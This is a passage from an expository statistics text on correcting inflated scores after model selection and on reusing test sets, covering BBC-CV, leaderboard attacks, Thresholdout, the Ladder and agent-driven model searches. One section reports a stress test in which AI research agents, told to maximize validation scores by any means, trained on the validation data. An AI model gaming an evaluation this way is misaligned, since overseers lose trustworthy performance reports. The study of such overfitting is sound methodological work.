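BBC-CV works with any metric, but it can distort AUC because the predictions for different folds come from different models. If one model generally gives higher probabilities than another, combining their predictions distorts the ranking. A newer version, BBC-F, avoids this by resampling whole folds. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2024) introduced BBC-F mainly to save time, since with 1,000 cases in ten folds it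 resamples 10 rows instead of 1,000.

In the example with three settings, suppose BBC-F draws fold 1 twice and fold 2 once. C has the lowest average error on these, so BBC-F scores it on fold 3, where its error is 35%. Of the 27 possible draws, 21 leave out at least one fold, and the average error over those 21 is 26.8%, close to the contrast estimate of 27.2%. Three folds are too few to rely on either estimate.

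Paraschakis and colleagues compared nine ways of calculating a confidence interval for a tuned model's AUC, using simulated data and 11 real data sets with 50 or 500 training cases. BBC-CV and BBC-F did best, judged by how often the interval contained the true AUC and how narrow it was. But three of the four researchers work for the company that sells the software used to train the models, and two of them helped develop BBC-CV. Independent confirmation would make the result more convincing.

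### Comparing the winner with the best of several equal models

*Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, by McLatchie and Vehtari, offers a check for when the analyst has only one overall score for each configuration. It compares the winner's score with the best score that luck alone would produce among K equally good models.

They score each model by leave-one-out cross-validation, using the logarithm of the probability density it gives to each left-out case. Higher scores are better. They then subtract the score of a simple baseline model and compare the largest difference with

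threshold = expected maximum of K standard normal draws × σ̂

Here σ̂ estimates how much the differences vary by chance. To calculate it, the analyst takes the differences above their median, squares each one's distance from the median, sums the squares, multiplies by 2/K and takes the square root. This is equivalent to fitting a half-normal distribution, the upper half of a bell curve. McLatchie and Vehtari use only the upper half because the differences are often skewed and the winner comes from that side.

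For 20 models, their version of Blom's approximation gives an expected maximum of 1.96. If σ̂ is 2, the threshold is 2 × 1.96, or about 3.9. A winner that beats the baseline by 3 could easily be no better than the rest, so they would average the models instead of choosing one. A winner that beats it by 8 probably has a real advantage.

In the earlier simulation with 100 observations, the chosen model predicted new data almost as well as the best candidate, so the main effect of selection was to inflate the score.

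The calculation assumes that the chance differences are independent and roughly normal. To check for unusually extreme values, the analyst can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest differences. Its shape parameter, k̂, is larger when extreme values are more common. If k̂ is too high, the variance may be infinite, which would make σ̂ meaningless, so she should use nesting or a bootstrap instead. The check needs at least ten models and can't detect every problem. For example, if many candidates are truly better than the baseline by different amounts, their real differences increase σ̂ and make the threshold too high.

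McLatchie and Vehtari also adapt the threshold to forward search, which starts with no features and adds the most helpful one at each step. Each step picks the best of many candidates, so the bias accumulates. If a step improves the score by less than the threshold, they subtract 1.5 times the threshold from that improvement. With a threshold of 3.9, an apparent gain of 3 becomes a loss of about 2.9. They leave larger gains unchanged, add up the corrected gains, and choose the number of features with the highest total.

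The factor of 1.5 is weakly supported, because its size comes from a single published example. The correction does have to be larger than the threshold, since leave-one-out scores tend to be too high on the samples where the fitted model is actually worse than usual. In a simulation with 100 features, of which 15 mattered, the corrected scores peaked close to the right number of features. With only 100 cases, they were still somewhat too high, and a factor of 2 worked better. On a real set of sonar recordings, the method overcorrected. The method is therefore better suited to deciding when to stop adding features than to reporting the final model's accuracy.

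### Lower confidence bounds

The analyst can report a lower confidence bound instead of a corrected score, such as an accuracy she can be 95% confident the chosen model reaches. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2022) describes how to calculate a bound that remains valid after she has compared several models on the evaluation data.

She sets aside part of the data, perhaps a quarter, and tunes on the rest. She then shortlists several configurations, such as all those scoring within one standard error of the best, and refits them on all the tuning data. She scores them on the cases she set aside and keeps the best. Her lower bound on its accuracy has to allow for this last choice.

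The bound comes from bootstrap tilting. For a single model, this method gives more weight to the cases the model got wrong, which lowers the model's weighted accuracy. It increases these weights until a score as high as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. The weighted accuracy at that point is the lower bound.

For a shortlist, the 5% must be stricter. Rink and Brannath draw thousands of bootstrap samples of the evaluation cases. In each sample, they convert every model's score to a percentile of its own scores and record the highest percentile any model reached. If the models make similar predictions, these highest percentiles are less extreme and the correction is smaller.

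They applied this to 698 breast tissue samples, using 523 for tuning and 175 for evaluation. A single preselected model had an accuracy of 96.0%, with a lower bound of 92.9%. The best of six shortlisted models also had an accuracy of 96.0%, with a lower bound of 92.8%. In simulations with 50 to 150 evaluation cases, the new bounds reached the intended 95% coverage more reliably than the alternatives. Shortlisting also led to slightly better final models, especially in small samples.

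The method needs no fits beyond those for the shortlist, but it fails if the chosen model gets every evaluation case right, because no reweighting can then lower its accuracy. In that case, the analyst can use an exact binomial bound. Paraschakis and colleagues also object that the method gives no point estimate and that the user must decide how to split the data.

If the analyst knows only the number of models m, she can use the Šidák adjustment, which replaces the usual 5% error rate with 1 − 0.95^(1/m). In the earlier example, 100 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the best one gets about 156 of 200 cases right, or 78%. A standard lower bound (Wilson's) is 73%, which is above the true accuracy. The Šidák adjustment for 100 models lowers the bound to 67%. The adjustment ignores how similar the models are, so it is often too cautious. For the shortlist of six in the breast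 tissue example, it lowered the tilting bound to 91.3%.

It is also possible to limit the average bias without assuming normal scores. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved that if no two of M scores are negatively correlated, the best score exceeds the best true value on average by at most

(M − 1)/M × √(sum of the variances of the M scores)

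They tested this on eight ways of running a Qwen language model, scored on the same 64 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The limit was 14.9 points of accuracy, but the actual overstatement was 3.1. The limit loosens as the number of models grows. For the 100 classifiers it is 32 points, while the expected overstatement is at most 8.1. No smaller limit holds for every possible distribution of such scores, but most real scores are far from the worst case.

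### Attempts missing from the record

All these methods can correct only for configurations whose results the analyst saved. If she saved only the winner's results, the fold gap is zero, the weighted mean is the winner's own error, and BBC-CV returns almost the original score.

Saving only the best few configurations is also misleading. Suppose the analyst keeps only the predictions of the top five of the 100 classifiers. Those five did well partly because they suited these 200 cases, so they will tend to do well on any subset of those cases. If the scores are independent, a normal approximation suggests that BBC-CV would estimate an accuracy of about 73% or 74%. With the predictions of all 100, it would estimate about 70%, which is correct.

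Even with a complete set of predictions, BBC-CV may not fully correct the winner's score. If the analyst filtered the features using all the data before cross-validation, information from the held-out folds has leaked into every stored prediction. If a program used earlier scores to decide what to try next, as Bayesian optimization and AI coding agents do, a different sample would have led it to different configurations. BBC-CV repeats only the choice among the recorded configurations, not the search that produced them. For such a search, the analyst needs nested cross-validation or an untouched test set.

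### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on what the analyst saved. The table applies if she set the list of configurations before seeing any scores and still has all their results, except where noted in the first column. The sample sizes are rough guides based on the published tests.

| What the analyst saved | Number of configurations | Number of cases | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every configuration's prediction for every case | Any | 20 or more; repeat with new folds below 100 | BBC-CV |
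| Every configuration's error in each fold | Any | About 100 or more | Contrast estimator; BBC-F for AUC |
| Every configuration's error on about 100 shared random splits | Up to a few dozen | About 40 or more, with a clear signal | Weighted mean |
| One overall score per configuration | 10 or more | About 100 or more | Comparison with the best of K equal models |
| Predictions from a shortlist on separate evaluation cases | A few to about 20 on the shortlist | 50 or more for evaluation | Tilting bound adjusted for the shortlist |
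| Only the winner's accuracy and the number of attempts | Any | Any, but the bound is very low in small samples | Šidák-adjusted bound |

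## Reusing one test set over many rounds

Most corrections for a winning score assume that the analyst listed her configurations before she saw any results. Often she instead uses each model's score to decide what to build next, then scores the new model on the same data. This is called adaptive reuse. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests that organisers of repeated competitions keep several test sets and turn the old test set into a validation set after each round. But new labelled data can be expensive, so it is useful to know how much a test set can be reused before its scores become unreliable.

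### Why feedback changes the problem

Suppose an analyst fixes K models in advance and scores them on n test cases. For any one model, the chance that its measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²), a result called Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that at least one of the K models is off by that much is at most K times as large. If she accepts a risk δ of this happening, then

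ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

The error bound grows with the square root of (log K)/n, where K is the number of models and n is the number of test cases. With 400 models and 4,000 cases, there is at least a 95% chance that every model's score is within 3.5 percentage points of its true accuracy. Doubling the number of models to 800 raises the bound only to 3.6 points.

This argument fails if earlier scores influenced the later models, because the test cases then helped to determine which models she scored. To fix it, we have to count every model she could have reached. A score on n cases can take n + 1 values, from none right to all right. If she uses a fixed rule to choose each model from the earlier scores, her second model could be any of n + 1 models, and her K-th could be any of (n + 1)^(K − 1). The logarithm of that number is (K − 1) × ln(n + 1), so the bound now grows with the square root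 of K/n, apart from a factor that depends on log n. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses the same count. In the example with 400 models, the bound rises from 3.5 points to 64, which is too large to be useful.

### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that makes the error grow at this rate, so the bound is not large merely because the argument is crude. Suppose the test set has 4,000 cases whose labels are coin flips, so every model's true accuracy is 50%. The attacker proceeds as follows.

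1. Submit 400 lists of random guesses and note each list's score.
2. In every list that scored below 50%, flip all the guesses.
3. For each case, take the majority vote of the 400 lists, and submit the result.

The final submission scores about 60%. A random list has a standard error of 0.79 points, so after the flips the average list is right on 50.63% of the cases. One such list is nearly worthless, but 400 of them give an average of 202.5 right votes per case. The standard deviation is 10 votes, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. As long as K is much smaller than n, the overstatement is roughly

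√(K/n) / π

If the attacker had reported the best of the 400 random lists, the score would have been about 52.3%. Combining the lists makes the overstatement more than four times as large, even though only the last submission depended on earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt's version of the attack discards the lists that score below half instead of flipping them. They tried it on a simulated leaderboard with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attacker doesn't need to know which 4,000. Rounding the scores does little to prevent the attack unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 points for n = 4,000. The competition site Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places.

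Many honest analysts, who would never submit random guesses, still use the feedback in much the same way when they keep the changes that raised the score and combine them into one model.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how this can happen in an ordinary-looking analysis. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with a random label and 10,000 features of pure noise. Their simulated analyst kept a feature only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and test sets and was larger than one standard deviation in both. She then took the 500 remaining features with the largest training correlations and classified each case by their vote.

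This classifier had a measured accuracy of over 63% on both the training set and the test set, but it was right only half the time on fresh data. The training and test results agreed only because she had used the test set to choose the features, though most readers would find that agreement reassuring.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test set. She can use the training set freely. When she submits a model, the program does the following.

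1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the test accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The program also adds a little noise to the threshold. Suppose a model gets 85% right in training and 84% on the test set. The analyst sees 85%, so she learns only that the model has not overfitted badly. If the test accuracy is 70% instead, she sees something like 70.6% and uses one unit of the budget. The method comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing much about any single person in the data. If the answers reveal little about any single test case, the analyst can't fit her models to those cases.

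In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its reported accuracy was within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the features slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The theory allows an enormous number of questions, provided that few of them use any of the budget. But the guarantee requires far more data than most people have. For 1,000 models, a budget of 10, and 95% confidence that every answer is within 5 points, the formula requires about 69 million test cases. The paper states that these settings are not meant for direct use, and its simulation used looser ones. The evidence that Thresholdout works at ordinary sample sizes therefore comes from the simulation, not the proof.

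Dwork and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-validation would not have prevented the overfitting in their experiment. Nested cross-validation could have, because a program can repeat the procedure they used. Thresholdout is meant for an analyst who chooses each step as she goes along.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler defence, called the Ladder, for competitions, where entrants mainly want to know whether they have improved. It gives a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin.

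1. Compute the error of the new submission.
2. If it is lower than the best released error by more than a fixed step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and release it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Here is an invented example with a step of one percentage point.

| Submission | Actual test error | Error the entrant sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 30% |
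| 3 | 28.7% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 29% |
| 5 | 27.1% | 27% |

The second and fourth submissions scored slightly higher than the ones before them, but the entrant can't see this, so she can't base later submissions on differences that may be luck.

This stops the majority-vote attack because random guesses rarely set a new record. Of 400 random lists, only six or seven would beat all the earlier ones, even if any improvement counted. The attacker therefore learns something useful about only a handful of lists instead of all 400. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the attack on the Ladder gained no more than the expected gain from picking the best random list.

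The Ladder's error provably grows at most roughly with the cube root of (log K)/n, where K is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Squaring the number of submissions therefore raises this bound by no more than about 26%. The guarantee covers only the best score so far. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² models for an analyst who chooses them adaptively in the worst possible way. The Ladder avoids this limit because it doesn't score every model.

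The right step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the two submissions case by case and releases a new score if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference. They call this test a heuristic. It is fairly lenient, since an equally good submission would pass about 15% of the time.

They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, which had 3,600 public test cases. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few swaps among the top ten that were not statistically significant. This competition had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it was needed.

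An entrant with several accounts can collect more feedback than the rules allow. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An organiser can avoid this increase by running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each entrant. Neither arrangement corrects a public leaderboard where entrants can hide their weaker results.

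### What happened on real benchmarks

The best-known evidence on how much adaptive reuse distorts real scores comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). By then, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets for about a decade, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger pictures in a thousand classes). Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They scored a wide range of published models on the new images, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

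| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Recht and colleagues argue that the drops mostly have a cause other than overfitting to the old test sets. They split each drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap, from tuning on the old test cases; a distribution gap, from differences between the old and new images; and sampling error, which is too small to matter much. If the adaptivity gap were large, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because their designers had seen more scores. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and models with higher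 original scores generally lost less. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. Fisher vectors and random features, which are older approaches than the neural networks in the table, also lost 11 points or more.

The new images therefore seem to be slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their ImageNet candidates, the models almost exactly matched their original accuracies. This is good evidence that the progress was real. It can't rule out a small adaptivity gap in any one model, because we can't tell how much of that model's drop came from harder images and how much from reuse of the test set.

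Kaggle competitions avoid this difficulty because the organisers normally split one pool of cases at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

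"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" looks most closely at the 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private test accuracy was between −2 and +2 points, with no clear tendency in either direction. The top 10% of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was usually less than a point. A stricter statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. However, with hundreds of thousands of test cases, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

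Five competitions had much larger gaps. One of them had a split that was not random. The other four had test sets that were small in some way: one had a public part of 90 cases, two had private parts of 100 and 209, and one had recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these five as outliers and suggest at least 10,000 test cases to protect against adaptive overfitting. That is reasonable for judging large competitions, but someone with 200 patients is in the same position as the four competitions with small test sets. Kaggle entrants also knew that the private score would decide the winner, so they had a reason not to tune too closely to the public one.

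### Why practice was milder than the worst case

Part of the answer may be that people already do something a little like the Ladder. Blum and Hardt note that an analyst is in effect following their method if she checks only whether her new model clearly beats the old one and ignores the exact score when it doesn't.

Researchers build similar models, which also reduces the bias from reusing a test set. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. For two models with the average accuracy of 75.6%, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their mistakes, which would shrink the bias from picking the best score by about a third.

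They also calculated how many models one can score on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still be 95% confident that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The answer is about 257,000 if the calculation ignores similarity between models, and roughly four times as many if it takes similarity into account. Both numbers assume the models were fixed in advance. When earlier scores influence later models, the calculation must count every model that different scores could have led to, which is a far larger number. Similarity helps there too, because many of those possible models would make nearly the same predictions. In an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, which did use earlier scores, randomly picked designs agreed on 97.5% of the images.

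The number of classes also matters. With two classes, a wrong guess reveals the right answer, so the attacker can flip a bad list into a good one. With 1,000 classes, a wrong guess still leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that in the worst case the number of queries needed for a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. (*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting is possible.)

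Real attackers have better starting points than random guesses, so Feldman and colleagues gave their attack a good ImageNet model and let it choose between the model's two most likely classes for each image. After 5,000 queries, their best attack had raised the measured accuracy by about 3 points. By the formula for coin flips, the same number of queries on 50,000 two-class cases would raise it by about 10 points. An analyst with a two-class problem, such as a diagnosis, therefore has less protection against inflated accuracy.

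### Counting the bits in a recipe

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on how many models researchers have tried or how many test scores they have seen. A model that can be described in k bits is one of at most 2^k models. Replacing K with 2^k in the bound for fixed models gives an error bound that grows with the square root of k/n.

A modern network has millions of parameters, far too many to list, but another researcher needs only the recipe for training it, because she can start again from different random values and get about the same accuracy. Arora and Zhang measure the recipe's length by imagining an "informed but unbiased" referee, who knows everything that people knew when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. The recipe can therefore include a well-established training method by name, but batch normalization,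 a later technique, has to be spelled out because it may have become popular partly by doing well on this test set.

They applied this to ResNet-152, an ImageNet model whose top five guesses missed the correct class on 4.49% of the images. Their shortest description took 426 bits, which limits the true error to 7.39% with 95% confidence. When they counted English words less generously and didn't assume that the referee knew an influential earlier model, the description took 1,032 bits and the limit rose to 9.49%. The true error could therefore be about twice the measured one, but the top five guesses would still include the correct class on about 90% of images. The result depends on the researchers' judgement of what the referee would understand, and in 2021 nobody could test that judgement.

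### AI research agents with almost no feedback

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) replaced the imaginary referee with an AI agent. An agent can start again with no memory of an earlier search, so they could control exactly what information it had about the validation data. All their agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus model.

The researchers used eight data sets. Five were for classification: census incomes, artificial gene-expression data, the sentiment of short texts, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other three were for image generation, predicting human preferences between answers, and language modelling. For each data set, an "explorer" agent repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model, and submitted it for scoring on a validation set. As in the AIRA2 experiment, a separate program did the scoring. The researchers kept a test set hidden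 from the agent.

In the first experiment, the explorer saw the full score for each version it tried, up to several hundred in all. The validation and test scores stayed close together on all eight tasks. The researchers saved 41 checkpoints, one each time the explorer set a new best score. For each checkpoint, another agent read the search record and summarised the winning recipe in 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result using the summary and the training data, but no validation data.

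It succeeded for 38 of the 41 checkpoints and failed for two on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. Summaries of 64 tokens did no better. In a separate test with a language model that had about 30 unusual design choices, compressing the recipe to 16 tokens worked, but compressing it to 8 did not.

The standard for success was fairly loose, since a reproduction passed if the explorer's score was at most 5% higher in relative terms. If the explorer got 94% right, a reproduction with 89.5% would pass despite making 75% more mistakes. The researchers also ran agents with no summary, which did about as well as the explorer's first attempt. These agents got 91% right on the sentiment task and 79% on census incomes. Searches on these tasks in the second experiment ended at about 94% and 82%, so an empty summary would probably have passed too. The gene-expression task is more convincing, because agents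 with no summary got 62%, the search in the second experiment reached about 75%, and the 32-token summaries passed at all four checkpoints.

In the second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each submission had beaten the previous best, a single bit of information, and never saw a score. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, though without the margin. The agents ran each condition three times. On all eight tasks, the final models' test results matched or slightly exceeded those of models from searches with full scores. The exact scores apparently added little, perhaps because the agents were choosing between recipes that differed clearly in quality.

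### The bound for 50 queries and seven improvements

One-bit feedback also makes it possible to calculate how far the validation score can be from the true value. The explorer received only yes or no answers from the validation set. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 submissions and stopped the search after seven improvements.

The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. The model at the j-th improvement therefore depends only on where the other j − 1 improvements fell among the remaining 49 submissions. The number of possibilities is

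N_j = C(49, j − 1)

where C(49, j − 1) is the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from 49. Each possibility leads to one model, and that model would be the same whatever cases the validation set contained. The bound for fixed models therefore applies, with N_j in place of K. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the seven improvements gives δ = 0.05/7, so

ε_j = √(ln(2N_j × 7/0.05) / (2n))

For the first improvement, N is 1, so with 5,000 cases the bound is √(ln(280)/10,000), or 2.4 percentage points. For the seventh, N is about 14 million and the bound is 4.7 points.

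| Improvement | Possible models | Bound with 5,000 cases | Bound with 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 points | 11.9 points |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 points | 15.4 points |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 points | 19.7 points |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 23.5 points |

If the explorer had seen full scores, the count for the last submission would have been 5,001^49 and the bound about 20 points. If it had fixed all 50 models in advance, the bound would have been 2.8 points. One-bit feedback therefore allows an adaptive search with a small increase in the bound.

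Bertran and colleagues also derive a version for accuracy that is tighter because it accounts for scores far from 50% being less noisy. On the five classification tasks, it gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual gaps between validation and test accuracy were 0 to 1.9 points.

An analyst with a few thousand validation cases can copy this arrangement with a program that holds the labels, reports only "improved" or "not improved", and stops at limits she set before seeing any results. If she runs three separate searches and keeps the best model, dividing the risk among the searches raises the bound from 4.7 points to 4.8, as long as no search uses results from another.

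The 32-token summaries have a much weaker guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 cases, the same kind of calculation gives about 20 points, because there are so many possible 32-token messages. Most of them would be gibberish, so the true figure is probably much smaller, but nobody has yet worked out how to count only the sensible ones. The guarantee also covers only the reproduced model, not the explorer's.

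### Pushing the agents to overfit

If short recipes explain the lack of overfitting, a result that comes from overfitting should be hard to reproduce from a summary. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told the explorers to maximize the validation score by any means and gave them the labeled validation cases. On some tasks they also made overfitting easier by using fewer validation cases (only 200 for CIFAR-10) or by adding wrong labels.

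The agents soon began to train on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the test score in relative terms. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so a failed reproduction suggests overfitting but doesn't prove it.

This overfitting was blatant because the agents could read the answers. An agent that sees only scores can overfit more subtly, for example by accumulating small changes that happen to suit the validation cases. The experiment doesn't show that a summary would expose this subtler overfitting. A search that gained two points by luck could easily pass a test that tolerates a 5% difference.

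### Small test sets and data the model has already seen

None of the main experiments used fewer than 5,000 validation cases, so they don't show that agents can safely reuse a small set. With 200 cases, the one-bit bound is 12 points at the first improvement and over 23 at the seventh, which is too wide for most purposes. The real error might be much smaller, but we can't judge this from the small validation sets in the stress test, because the agents there had the labels. With so few cases, nested cross-validation is the better choice.

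The bound also assumes that the agent knows nothing about the validation cases except what the answers reveal, but a language model may have seen a public data set in its pretraining text. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains their results: the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and reproductions got worse when the summaries became very short. They also made the agents train their ImageNet models from scratch, since a ready-made network might have learned from the validation images. They accept that only data collected after the language model was trained would address the concern more directly.

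Even a model that has memorized no test images was probably trained on years of papers about which methods work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers chose those methods partly for their scores on the same test sets. Claude is therefore informed but not unbiased in Arora and Zhang's sense, and a 32-token summary can rely on knowledge from the test set without stating it. The artificial gene-expression data, generated for the study, avoid most of this problem, but they are only one of the eight data sets.

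## Judging a reported score

A reader who sees a published accuracy usually can't rerun the search or inspect its log. She can still learn a lot by asking five questions in this order:

1. What data did the researchers use to choose the winner?
2. How many configurations did they try?
3. How alike were those configurations?
4. How large was the test set?
5. Did they tune the baseline as hard as their own method?

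The most important question is whether the researchers used the test set to choose the winning configuration. If they chose it on other data and scored it once on the test set, the number of configurations they tried doesn't bias the test score.

### A gain of 1.5 points over the baseline

Suppose researchers report a classifier that gets 81.5% of 1,000 test cases right, while an existing baseline gets 80%. They tried 50 variants. The correlation between any two variants' results is 0.8, and so is the correlation between any variant's results and the baseline's.

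If the researchers chose the winning classifier on separate validation data, a 1.5-point gain is fairly good evidence that it is more accurate. If the two classifiers were equally accurate, the winner would lead by at least 1.5 points only about 3% of the time.

If they scored all 50 variants on the test set and reported the best, the gain means much less. The standard error of one score is 1.26 points. The correlation shrinks the part that affects the ranking by a factor of √(1 − 0.8), or 0.447, and the expected maximum of 50 standard normal draws is 2.25. Selection among equals would therefore produce an average gain of

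1.26 × 0.447 × 2.25 ≈ 1.3 points

A gain of 1.5 points or more would occur about 35% of the time even if no variant were better than the baseline. But subtracting the full 1.3 points to get a true gain of 0.2 would overcorrect if one variant is clearly ahead, because the bias is smaller in that case.

The table shows how the verdict changes with the details. All the figures use a normal approximation.

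| Variants | Test cases | Correlation | Average gain from luck | Chance of a gain of 1.5 points or more from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.3 points | 35% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.7 points | 11% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 points | Practically zero |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 points | 70% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.6 points | 0.3% |

With five variants, the gain is suggestive but could still be luck. With 10,000 cases, it is almost certainly real, even after 50 attempts.

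The correlation matters as much as anything else in the table, but researchers rarely report it. Readers can estimate it if the predictions of at least two variants are published. At 80% accuracy, one variant is right and the other wrong on about 160 of the 1,000 cases if the correlation is 0.5, 64 if it is 0.8, and 16 if it is 0.95. If no predictions are available, readers can try a high value for small adjustments to one model and a lower one for unrelated algorithms.

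A missing count of attempts matters less. If the researchers made 500 attempts instead of 50, the average gain from luck rises only from 1.3 to 1.7 points, as long as test scores didn't guide what they tried next.

### Was the baseline tuned as hard?

The calculation assumes the researchers fixed the baseline beforehand. If they also picked the baseline as the best of 50 on the same cases, both scores are too high by similar amounts, so the difference between them is roughly fair.

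A more common worry is that the baseline was tuned too little. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, mention leaving competing methods at their default settings as one way to design a study in a new method's favour. The gain can then be real without being due to the new method. If tuning would have raised the baseline from 80% to the new method's 81.5%, the new method has no advantage. A larger test set wouldn't reveal this, because it would only make the unfair comparison more precise.

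*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed, as a partial remedy, that researchers report the best validation score they would expect after one trial, two trials and so on, rather than only the best score they found. They can calculate these expected scores from a single random search. Suppose five random configurations of a new method score 76%, 78%, 79%, 80% and 82%, and five of the baseline score 79%, 79.5%, 80%, 80% and 80.5%. For a budget of two trials, we take every possible pair of scores within each method and average the higher ones.

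| Trials | New method, expected best | Baseline, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 80.5% |

The baseline is better for someone who can run only one trial, and the new method is better with more trials. Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal in classifying sentences into five levels of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to about ten trials, and a neural network did better after that.

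These curves make the tuning effort visible, but they don't remove selection-induced bias. They show validation scores, so part of the rise from one trial to five is luck. Comparing methods at equal numbers of trials can also be unfair if one method takes much longer to train, or if its developers already know which settings work.

### Two methods from finance

Investors often backtest trading strategies, which means testing them on past prices. A computer can try thousands of strategies on the same few years of prices, so the best result is often due to luck.

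White's Reality Check, published in 2000, tests whether the best of many strategies really beats a benchmark. It also works for classifiers if the researchers saved every variant's result on every test case.

1. Calculate each variant's average gain over the baseline, and note the largest.
2. Draw test cases at random with replacement, using the same draw for every variant.
3. Recalculate each variant's average gain on the drawn cases and subtract its original gain, so that only noise remains.
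4. Record the largest of these values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the value from step 4 is at least as large as the original largest gain.

In the example with 50 variants and 1,000 cases, the p-value would be about 0.35. The analyst doesn't need to estimate the correlation between the variants' scores, because using the same cases for every variant preserves it. For market returns, White resampled blocks of neighbouring periods because returns on nearby days are related.

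Because step 3 of the test assumes that every variant is exactly as good as the baseline, adding poor variants can make a real improvement look like luck. Hansen's 2005 refinement first divides each gain by its standard error, so that noisy variants don't dominate. It also stops a variant from affecting the result if the variant scores more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors below the baseline, where n is the number of cases. In the example, that cut-off is about 1.6 points below the baseline.

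The second method is for the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return, above what a safe investment pays, by the standard deviation of its returns. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct it for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. They first calculate the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average:

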